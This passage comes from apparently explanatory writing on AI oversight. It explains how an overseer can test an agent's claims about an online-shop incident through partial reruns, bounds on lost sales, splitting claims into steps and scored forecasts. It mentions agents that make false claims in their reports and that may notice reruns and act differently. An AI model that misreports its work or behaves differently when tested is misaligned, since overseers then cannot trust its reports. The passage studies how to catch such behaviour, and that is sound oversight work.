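Reruns of real work are less exposed to this problem than artificial tasks. If the lock-file agent was repairing a real project, it made its claim before anyone restored the container, so noticing the rerun can affect only the continuation. The overseer can estimate the effect of recognition by comparing the agent's rate of false claims in real resettable work with its rate in artificial tasks. A higher rate in real work would be a warning sign, although harder tasks could also explain it.

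### Work that can be partly reset

Many tasks combine parts that can be restored with parts that can't. Suppose an agent maintains the code of an online shop. At 14:00 some customers start getting errors when they try to pay. The agent releases a patch instead of rolling back to the previous version of the code, and later defends this choice in its report. The overseer has the repository, a copy of the database from 14:00 and a log of customers' requests, but can't restore the customers.

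| Claim | What the overseer can rerun | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| "Rolling back would have brought back the old login bug" | Build the previous version and run the login tests | Very little, if the tests cover the bug |
| "The old code wouldn't have worked with the new database" | Run the old code on the copy from 14:00 | Differences between the copy and the live system |
| "The old version would have been too slow that afternoon" | Send it the recorded requests at their original pace | Requests that customers would have made only after a rollback |
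| "Rolling back would have lost more sales" | Count the recorded payments that fail in the old version | Whether those customers would have tried again |
| "Customers would have complained anyway" | Check whether they would still have seen an error | How they would have reacted |

These tests need a realistic copy of the system. Huo and colleagues note that testing an agent's work end to end usually requires an environment that is deployed or close to it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis say they haven't shown that their procedure works with containers, databases or virtual machines.

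A partial rerun can still settle a claim about customers if it limits the possible answers enough. Suppose 30 payments failed after the patch, and the log records that 20 of those customers tried again and paid, so the patch lost 10 sales. The overseer then sends the recorded payments to the old version. If 80 fail, rolling back would have lost between 0 and 80 sales, depending on how many customers would have tried again and paid, so the agent's claim that it "would have lost more" remains open. If only 8 fail, rolling back would have lost at most 8 sales, and the claim is false. This assumes that customers would have made the same payments after a rollback.

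The overseer can also split a claim into steps. The claim "Rolling back would have prevented the complaints" requires that the old version worked and that customers with a working shop wouldn't have complained. If the rerun shows that the old version had the same error, the claim loses its main support. If the old version worked, the second step is still a matter of judgment, and the overseer should record it as one instead of marking the whole claim as confirmed.

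For future decisions, the shop can show two versions to randomly chosen groups of customers, which is Holland's statistical approach. This measures how real people react, but it can't show what would have happened at 14:00 on the day of the failure. A bad version also loses sales while the test runs.

The overseer can ask the agent for forecasts about the action it took, such as how many customers will complain by Friday, and score them with the Brier rule once the outcome is known. This requires no restore, and the scores give some evidence of the agent's accuracy about customers, which no sandbox provides. An agent that accurately forecasts complaints after a patch probably understands the customers better than one that doesn't, but its statements about the rollback remain unverified.
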